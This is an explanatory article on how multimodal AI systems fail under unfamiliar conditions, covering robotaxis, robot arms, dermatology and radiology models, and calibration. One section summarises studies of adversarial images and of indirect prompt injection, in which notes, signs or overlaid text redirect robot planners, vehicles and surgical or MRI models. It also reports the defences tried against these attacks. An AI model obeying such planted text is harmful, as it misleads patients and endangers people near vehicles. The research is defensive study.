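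A failure can also have more than one cause. In its June filing, Waymo attributes the incidents to failing to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. Better recognition would correct only the first problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. More training images of floods would not by themselves correct that response.

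Advance information about closures is a useful second defence because it doesn't depend on recognising cones. But a list of planned construction zones won't include a lane that police closed five minutes ago.

Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and stresses that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 closure. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the company is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. Waymo also points to a crash rate well below that of human drivers. Both this claim and the regulator's complaint can be true, because cars with a low average crash rate can still handle one kind of scene badly. Road workers bear most of the risk in that kind of scene, and the fleet's good record elsewhere does not benefit them.

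### Robots at a rearranged table

Robot researchers can test for shift more directly by changing one feature of a scene at a time. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its standard test scenes closely resemble the training demonstrations, so a model can score well by repeating them.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models while varying the camera angle, the robot arm's starting position, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the wording of the instruction. The models were especially sensitive to the camera angle and the arm's starting position. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

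Changing the wording of instructions did surprisingly little harm, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because further tests found that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. For example, a robot that always puts the can on the tray will do so however that request is worded, but it will also do so when someone asks for the cup.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test fell to 0.0% in LIBERO-PRO's most general setting. The models had evidently memorised sequences of movements, because they made the same grasping movement when the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and did not change their movements when the instruction was gibberish.

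The tests show that a standard LIBERO score is almost useless for predicting how a robot model will perform when the table is rearranged. Robot models may still be able to cope with change despite a score of zero. A model can master a narrow set of demonstrations without learning more than they require, and training on more varied ones may produce better results. The tests also suggest keeping the conditions of use close to those in training, which a factory can do by bolting the camera in place, marking where the objects go and controlling the lighting, but a hospital ward or a family kitchen can't.

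### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A robot's own movements can also cause a shift. Most of these models learn by imitation. Developers record a person guiding the arm through a task and train the model to predict the person's next movement from the camera images. Because the person is skilled, the recordings contain few examples of a gripper in the wrong place.

That gap makes compounding error so damaging, because each mistake takes the arm further from anything in the recordings. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since a mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next.

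The harm a slip does depends on whether the robot can recover. In a task of 200 steps with a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step, a robot that corrects every slip at once makes 0.2 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, a slip ruins all the steps that follow, and the average rises to about 19. For a slip rate ε and a task of T steps, the average is εT with immediate recovery and roughly εT²/2 with none, as long as εT is small. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the average if the robot recovers at once and nearly quadruples it if the robot never recovers. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that errors in imitation learning can grow with the square of the task's length in this way.

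In the same example, a 10% chance of recovery at each step cuts the average from 19 wrong steps to about two, which is about what making slips ten times rarer would achieve. Training a robot to recover can therefore help as much as a large gain in accuracy, though a test that scores single predictions against a recording wouldn't measure this ability.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. The trained model controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reaches, and the developers add these examples to the training data. After several rounds, the data cover the model's own mistakes as well as the expert's good practice. However, this method requires letting an imperfect robot make mistakes, which is acceptable when it handles plastic cups but not when it is a car near road workers. Developers of driverless cars can use simulation instead, but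 only for mistakes that the simulator reproduces faithfully.

Like the misplaced gripper, a car that has already passed the cones has to recover from a mistake. Two parts of Waymo's June update, the lower speed inside a possible construction zone and the extra remote help, were for helping the car recover rather than stopping it from entering. They can limit the harm even when recognition fails.

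### Skin lesions and uneven skill

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will do on one particular kind of image. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the most capable models of October 2026, on images of 200 skin lesions. He compared them with Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015, after spending about twenty minutes training it further on 68,011 skin images.

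A biopsy had established the diagnosis of every lesion. For each one, the models received a close-up photograph and an image taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures under the surface of the skin. They had to choose among six diagnoses, four of which mean the patient needs further care.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
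| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The two general models have almost the same total but very different skills. GPT-6 Astra identified every basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it overused that diagnosis, giving it to 75 lesions, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 also overused actinic keratosis. In one case, both models called an invasive melanoma on the ear a harmless growth and advised that the patient could go home.

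If each model's accuracy on each diagnosis stayed the same, a different mix of patients would give the two models different overall accuracy. In a clinic where 80% of lesions were moles and the other five diagnoses made up 4% each, Claude Fable 5.1 would be right 61% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 36%. If half the lesions were basal cell carcinomas and the other diagnoses made up 10% each, GPT-6 Astra would be right 68% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 55%. A hospital could not tell from the published totals which model was better for its own patients.

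The 20-point gap between Inception v3 and the other two is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Inception v3's lead on melanoma could be, since 13 correct out of 30 is hardly distinguishable from 11. It missed more than half of the melanomas and called 14 of them harmless.

The comparison also favoured Inception v3 because its training images and the test images both came through the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, so they were probably taken with similar equipment and in similar ways. Lynch had removed the test lesions, and all other photographs of the same lesions and patients, from the training data. The general models had no special preparation. Testing the models on photographs from patients' own phones would show how much of Inception v3's lead remains on unfamiliar images.

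The test was also harder than ordinary practice. Every harmless lesion had worried a doctor enough to prompt a biopsy, and half the lesions were cancerous or precancerous. The models had no patient history, whereas a dermatologist would ask whether the mole had changed. The scores therefore don't show how often the models would be wrong in a clinic, though these conditions were the same for all three systems.

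Other work suggests that specialised training matters more than the age of the design. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* summarises a study in which PanDerm, a modern model built for dermatology, correctly identified 72.2% of lesions, compared with 56.7% for an older network. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2%. A multimodal version of PanDerm scored 66.3%, so the extra information didn't help there.

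### From selected images to whole scans

Skill with single pictures doesn't carry over reliably to three-dimensional scans such as CT and MRI, which can run to hundreds of slices. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 360 published teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Two radiologists graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had produced each one. Every model averaged below 1.5 on both sets.

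Every model scored higher with the patient's history and a few images selected by a radiologist than with the history alone. On the routine cases, the researchers then replaced the selected images with the whole scan, supplied as a video or a long series of frames. All eight models that could process every frame scored 5% to 31% lower than they had with the selected images. With only a fifth of the frames, eight of the ten models still scored lower.

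A radiologist had already found the abnormality and chosen the slices that show it, so the selected images contain part of the diagnosis. The drop therefore reflects the loss of that help as well as any difficulty with three dimensions. It is still the relevant comparison for a hospital, because finding the right slice is much of the work.

Scores on the teaching cases were also a poor guide to scores on routine ones. With images, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on teaching cases and 0.79 on routine ones, while the Chinese open model InternVL3-78B rose from 0.48 to 0.75, so o3's lead shrank from 0.66 points to 0.04. The language of the histories doesn't seem to explain o3's lower score on routine cases, since translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores of all ten models.

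Results for rare and common diseases showed a similar reversal. On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. On the routine cases, when given only the patient's history, seven did better on common diseases. Teaching collections tend to include striking examples of rare diseases, and the source of these cases has been publishing them since 1999, so the models may have trained on some of them. A good score on rare diseases in a public collection is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise a rare disease in an emergency department.

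### Do methods built for shift help?

The field of multimodal domain generalisation develops training methods meant to prepare multimodal systems for unfamiliar conditions. A domain is a set of cases collected under similar conditions, such as videos from one kitchen. Developers train a network on some domains and test it on another that was left out of training. Some methods separate the information that modalities share from the information specific to each, while others stop one modality from dominating.

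In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight such methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. Every method had the same data, tuning budget and rule for choosing the final network. As an upper reference, the researchers also trained networks directly on the target domain. The last column below shows the share of the gap between ordinary training and this reference that the best method closed.

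| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% | 45% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| Faults in motors (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

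Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for cartoons and sentiment but too harsh for motors and kitchens. However, the table makes the methods look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. MBCD, the best on kitchens, came last on motors, below ordinary training. MOOSA would have been a reasonable choice for a developer who had to pick one method in advance. It beat ordinary training on all four tasks, by between one and eight points, but still left most of the gap open on each.

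Varied training data seem to matter more. Every method was less accurate when trained on motors running under one condition instead of three, and in the hardest transfer accuracy ranged from 2% to 18%. Where a developer can get data from the target conditions, training on them would improve accuracy more than any of these methods.

Very broad pretraining helps when it covers the new conditions. CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, scored 91.1% on the people, animals and cartoons without any training on the task, nearly as high as the networks trained on the target. CLIP learned from a huge collection of web images that probably included cartoons, so its score may owe more to familiarity than to an ability to handle new conditions. On the kitchen videos, which show fine hand movements from the wearer's viewpoint, the best general model reached only 39.7%, 20 points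 below what ordinary training achieved.

None of the methods made the systems robust to poor inputs. In the test with people, animals and cartoons, blurring the video lowered scores by 8 to 13 points and changed the methods' ranking. SimMMDG fell from second on clean video to seventh. Adding a third modality did not consistently help, and it lowered accuracy for some methods.

A system that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions would be less dangerous if it could detect them. Dong and colleagues tested this by adding kitchen videos, whose actions were outside the task, and measuring how often a network gave a kitchen clip a higher novelty score than a clip that belonged to the task. Guessing would score 50%. Networks averaged 57% with ordinary training and 62% with the best method. When the task clips were cartoons, every network trained on people and animals scored below 50%, probably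 because the cartoons were less like the training videos than the kitchen clips were.

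## Inputs made to deceive the system

Rare scenes and dirty lenses cause failures by accident, but an attacker can deliberately search for the inputs a system handles worst. Each added modality gives the attacker another type of input to try. To attack a chatbot that accepts only text, an attacker has to get text into it. If the same model controls a robot using camera images, anyone who can put a poster in the camera's view can give it an input without touching its software.

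NIST (2025), the US standards institute, found in its review of attacks on machine learning that combining modalities doesn't necessarily protect a model. Altering one modality, such as the image, can be enough even when the others are intact, and attackers can also alter several at once. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* reports a slightly more hopeful result. A model that combined medical images with written reports stayed accurate when the images changed imperceptibly, though it failed under larger changes. But the attack was a simple, single-step one, and a stronger attack might have succeeded with smaller changes.

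### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that the model's output changes. For a model f and an image x, it is an image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value and ε is the limit. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, set ε as high as 8/255, so no value moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a difference most people would hardly notice.

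Such small changes can have large effects because an image contains so many values. Suppose a model computes a score by adding up n colour values, each with a weight of +w or −w. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about εw√n. An attacker who matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight moves the score by εwn, which is √n times as far. An image of 896 by 896 pixels with three colour channels has 2.4 million values, so the attacker's change moves the score about 1,550 times as far as random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave much like this sum when the changes are small. The same arithmetic applies to each number in the model's internal representation of the image.

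Colour values in an image vary almost continuously, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate how to change them to raise its error fastest. Text is harder to alter unnoticed because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and a reader may spot a substitution. Attackers without access can develop the change on a similar model and try it on the target, or they can query the target repeatedly. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

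Ordinary testing measures average error over a sample of inputs, so it reveals almost nothing about the worst input an attacker could find. Suppose one in a billion of the permitted changes to an X-ray flips the diagnosis. A million random trials would have a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an attacker who calculates which changes push the model towards an error might need ten steps. A model that is 99.9% accurate on a test set can therefore still be wrong on every image an attacker alters.

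Attacking the model is a better test, but an attack may fail only because the tester searched badly for inputs that deceive it. NIST describes one study in which attacks broke 13 published defences and another in which they bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

### False words and hidden instructions

The least obvious way to deceive a model is to alter an image's pixels. An attacker can also put misleading words in a scene or on a scan, and the model then uses them as evidence. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The effect is similar to that of an honest mistake in a doctor's note, but the attacker chooses the wording and timing.

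The third kind is an instruction inside an image that the system follows as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, although some medical studies also use "prompt injection" for false statements. The text may be plainly visible or too faint for people to see. Unlike a false statement, which can corrupt the answer to the user's question, an instruction can make the system do a different task.

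### Medical images with false text

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain MRI studies showed a tumour, using 600 studies and 27,000 model runs in all. On clean images, the median model was 69% accurate and wrongly reported a tumour in about 41% of tumour-free studies.

When the researchers placed a visible radiology report in the image, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study. Text that human reviewers couldn't see raised the median false-alarm rate to 84% and lowered accuracy to 43%. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced the rate only to 67%, and three models still raised a false alarm every time.

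None of these models had been validated for diagnosis. As with the misleading notes in *MC-CXR*, relying on a written report is partly reasonable for a model that reads scans poorly. Relying on hidden text is harder to justify, since there is no reason to hide a real report.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of surgery and colonoscopy. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and objects left in the body. The researchers added a false statement to the question or overlaid one on the video, and ran every test three times. The table shows average accuracy.

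| Model | No attack | False text in question | Overlay in first frame only | Overlay in last frame only | Overlay throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 24% |

Altering one frame of a 30-second clip, which usually had 750 frames, lowered o4-mini-high's score by more than 20 points. Models often sample only some of a video's frames, so the altered frame may be a larger share of what the model processes.

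A false "no bleeding" message lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 100% to 77%, and the opposite message lowered it from 90% to 67% on clips without bleeding. Each of these tests used only ten clips. Text styled as an ordinary equipment readout misled o4-mini-high as often as the obvious overlay did, but was less effective on the other models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having staff watch the display isn't a sufficient safeguard.

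Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering. The false text corrupted these descriptions too, which they take as evidence that it disrupts visual processing itself. That inference is weak because a model may write a description to fit an answer it has already taken from the text. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

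### Signs that redirect robots and vehicles

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot arm's movements. The task was to put fruit in a blue basket. The researchers placed one of 20 misleading notes on the table and gave each model a photograph taken from above. They used three layouts and three wordings of the command, and ran each combination ten times. The study measured only the models' plans, since no arm moved. A harmless note never caused the errors that the attacks aimed for.

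The models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. The success rate was therefore roughly the share of trials in which a model mentioned the note times the share of those trials in which it complied.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
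| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Notes that claimed official authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command, while notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. More complete commands worked more often on both models. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule failed unless the user had stated a rule for them to replace.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to search for signs that would deceive a model from many viewpoints. In one test, a small robotic vehicle should have stopped because another vehicle was in its path. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead and 93% with one beside it. For the open model InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. One GPT-4o response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign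 as a reason to proceed. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted a drone from a clear roof to one covered in debris in 92% of runs.

Products already on the road may be harder to attack than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding stop and speed-limit signs from the recognition systems in four commercial car models. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though an attack that worked on a particular car could work every time.

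One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time on each chance succeeds overall only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a fake sign that works 10% of the time on each chance succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real gap is smaller because successive camera frames look alike, but a model's failure rate can still differ greatly from the car's. These sign-recognition systems also don't follow written instructions as a vision-language model can, so the result offers little reassurance about the attacks in *CHAI*.

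### What each defence guarantees

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data with their correct answers. Malik and colleagues found that a vision encoder trained this way at very large scale improved question-answering accuracy under strong attacks by 11.7% on average over earlier defences. Continuing the adversarial training on the whole model added 4.3%. When they started from an ordinary encoder, however, the same training lowered accuracy on both clean and altered images. The method does not guarantee protection against attacks that testers have not tried. It also usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, and NIST warns that it may become too expensive as the number of modality combinations grows.

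Filtering the input takes fewer resources. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all text in the photograph before the model received it. When they instead told the models to ignore text, attacks still succeeded 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 0.3% against Gemini. When the model checked its plan in a second call, the rates were 4.1% and 2.9%. But a filter protects only against the text it detects, and a robot that can't read labels shouldn't handle medicines. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that obeyed an advertisement reading "TURN RIGHT". Covering all text would prevent that error, but it would also hide the words on signs the model needs to obey, such as the "Road Closed" sign it ignored in another example.

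Filters for altered pixels are hard to make reliable. NIST cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Malik and colleagues found that randomly transforming images restored much of an ordinary model's accuracy, but their attacker didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knows about them can design changes that still work after the image is transformed.

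Certified methods offer a mathematical guarantee. The best known, randomized smoothing, runs a model on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, that answer can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies for which the system gives the answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, then r is 0.32. If a change of that size is spread evenly over 2.4 million values, each value moves by about a twentieth of a brightness step, compared with the eight steps in Malik and colleagues' test. More noise can increase r, but it also makes the image harder to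 read.

The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. The guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level, because the software estimates p from a sample. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer in free text and found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss.

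*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates for text and images do not certify the whole system. Suppose a decision flips when its score moves by 10 points, and permitted changes to the text or the image can each move it by 6. Changing both can then flip the decision, even though changing either one alone cannot. The paper derives a joint certificate and applies it to a filter for harmful combinations of text and pictures. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certifying the whole chain, from fusion to following instructions, remains difficult. None of these small bounds covers a poster placed in the scene, which changes far too many pixels.

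Checking sensors against each other can help against posters, because an attacker then has to deceive both sensors consistently. In Burbano and colleagues' vehicle test, a distance sensor would have detected the obstacle regardless of the sign's wording. This defence works only for facts that both sensors measure, so it cannot verify the wording itself.

The last defence is to limit what the system may do. NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and restrict a model's permissions accordingly. A separate controller could stop a vehicle whenever an obstacle is too close, and hospital software could prevent a model from changing prescriptions. If the limit is outside the model and works correctly, text in an image can't override it. The limit doesn't make the model's answers correct, though, and a false "no bleeding" message can do harm even if the model takes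 no action.

### Where attackers are rare

How much these attacks matter depends on who would gain from them. The face-verification service ID.me, which US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and other people's photographs. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

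Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists on how common such attacks are in surgery. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that one false word cut models' accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions from about 60% to nearly zero. It treats this as an upper bound on vulnerability because the attacker knew every correct diagnosis and always supplied a wrong one.

A hospital whose model misreads 10% of 1,000 X-rays a day has 36,500 errors a year. Ten successful attacks would barely change that total, so ordinary errors deserve most of the hospital's effort. But attacks don't occur at a steady rate, as equipment faults might. Someone who broke into the connection between the scanner and the model could alter every image taken that day, and a sign that deceives one robotaxi may deceive every car with the same software. It is therefore worth protecting the scanner's connection and limiting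 the model's permissions even if nobody has attacked the hospital yet.

The weakness can also cause errors without an attacker. A model that follows false text will also follow an old report in a screenshot or another patient's label on a scan. A hospital can check for this by adding harmless, irrelevant and incorrect text to a few hundred old scans and counting how many answers change.

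## Confidence, abstention and handing cases to a person

A hospital can use an error-prone system if the system passes most of the doubtful cases to a doctor. System B, the imaginary X-ray reader, gets 100 of its 1,000 daily films wrong with no known pattern, so a radiologist has to check all 1,000. Suppose B now attaches a confidence figure to each answer. The figure is 99% for 800 films, of which B gets 796 right, and 85% for the other 200, of which it gets 104 right. A radiologist who reads only those 200 films, and reads them correctly, removes 96 of the 100 errors. Four errors remain among the other 800 films, a rate of 0.5%.

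Researchers call this selective prediction and describe it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, here 0.5%. The system abstains on the remaining cases, meaning it declines to answer and passes them on.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy:

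ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. B was right on 99.5% of the films where its stated confidence was 99%, and on 52% of those where it was 85%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.33, or 0.07.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For B, the correct answer has the higher score in 85% of pairs and ties in nearly 15%, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

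Suppose B stated 90% confidence on every film. Because B is right on 90% of films, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A radiologist who checked 200 films could not use the score to choose them, and would find about 20 errors instead of 96. The score would be useless for finding errors, yet better on calibration error, the measure most people associate with honest confidence. The improved calibration of recent AI agents is therefore of limited help in finding their failures.

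Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. Once testers find that a stated 85% corresponds to an actual rate of 52%, the software can display 52% instead. The order of the films stays the same, so the AUROC does too. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) cites research on medical images in which such recalibration lowered calibration error without improving discrimination.

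Good calibration on average can also hide a group of patients for whom the stated confidence is badly wrong. System A is right on every adult and wrong on every child. If children made up a tenth of the patients and the system stated 90% confidence on every film, it would be perfectly calibrated overall.

### When an answer is worth giving

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, G the gain from a correct answer and L the loss from an error. If handing the case over counts as zero, answering is worthwhile when

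pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (L + G)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer when its probability of being correct is at least 0.5. If an error does nine times as much harm, this threshold rises to 0.9. Handing a case over uses a radiologist's limited time, which lowers the threshold to (L − C) / (L + G), where L is the harm from an error, G is the benefit of a correct answer and C is the loss from using the radiologist's time. With L = 9, G = 1 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.8.

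Different answers to the same question can need different confidence thresholds. A false report of a collapsed lung leads to a second look, while a false all-clear may send the patient home. If a false all-clear does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should give an all-clear only when the probability that it is correct is above 0.99. A single threshold of 0.9 would be dangerous here. If 95% of films show no collapsed lung, a model could ignore the films and answer "no" every time with 95% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated and pass the threshold, but miss every collapsed lung.

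The rule also needs the true chance that an answer is right, which a model's stated confidence may not match. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) addresses this problem for the MIR, the Spanish examination that allocates doctors to specialist training. A wrong answer loses a third of the marks that a correct one earns, so answering breaks even at a 1/4 chance of being right. A model that divides its confidence among four options always gives at least one of them 1/4 or more, so by its own figures it would never leave a question blank. The researchers instead sort the model's answers to seven other years' exams into ten groups by confidence, and use the accuracy of the matching group as the chance of being right. If answers with 40% stated confidence had been right only a fifth of the time, the model would leave such a question blank.

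### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) became one of the clearest tests of whether models decline the right cases, although its original version didn't allow them to decline. It collected 50 difficult cases, 24 from CT, 13 from MRI and 13 from X-rays, each with one unambiguous diagnosis. The prompt asked for only the diagnosis and forbade any statement of uncertainty. An exact match scored 1 and a partly correct answer 0.5.

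Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, so these scores are a poor guide to error rates on a hospital's ordinary films.

The gap narrowed quickly. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's new model on the same cases. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. It also diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel.

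Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper's breakdown gives trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which can't average to their reported overall score of 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, those figures come to 56%, which is above Gemini's web score and level with its average through the programming interface. Its three runs through that interface also ranged from 52% to 60%, a wider spread than its reported six-point lead.

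Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from 2026, has 200 cases and lets a model answer "I don't know". The team at Ashoka University in India tested 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Human experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758.

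That model was Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the human experts, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well a model hands cases over to a person. Two imaginary models that give every answer at full confidence show how the rankings can differ. The maximum score is 2,000 points, which works out at ten per case.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score | Score if errors cost nine times as much |
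|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 | −7,000 |
| Model Y | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 | −900 |

Model X gets more diagnoses right but loses most of its points on the other 90. The Decoder reports that several real models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The open and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong, often with medium to high confidence.

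The last column shows how lenient the official scoring is. The penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. If the penalty were nine times as large, Model Y would also score below zero, and a hospital would do better to send every case to a radiologist. The model that leads Radiology's Last Exam therefore has better judgement than the others tested, but its confident answers aren't necessarily safe to accept. The test included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which are older than the models in Lynch's skin-lesion test, and the team plans to keep adding new models.

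### Stated confidence and agreement between runs

A developer who needs a confidence score can ask the model for a percentage or run the case many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared these two methods on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. They ran four models 20 times on each case at a temperature of 1.

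They also tried a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by the average confidence the model stated for it. An answer that appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% gets 48. The table gives the accuracy of each model's first answer and the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
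| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Agreement between its runs separated them far better, and the confidence intervals for the two measures don't overlap. For the other three models, the differences between the measures are too small for 94 cases to show which is better, and Claude's stated confidence did slightly better than agreement. A developer would have to test both measures on the model they plan to use.

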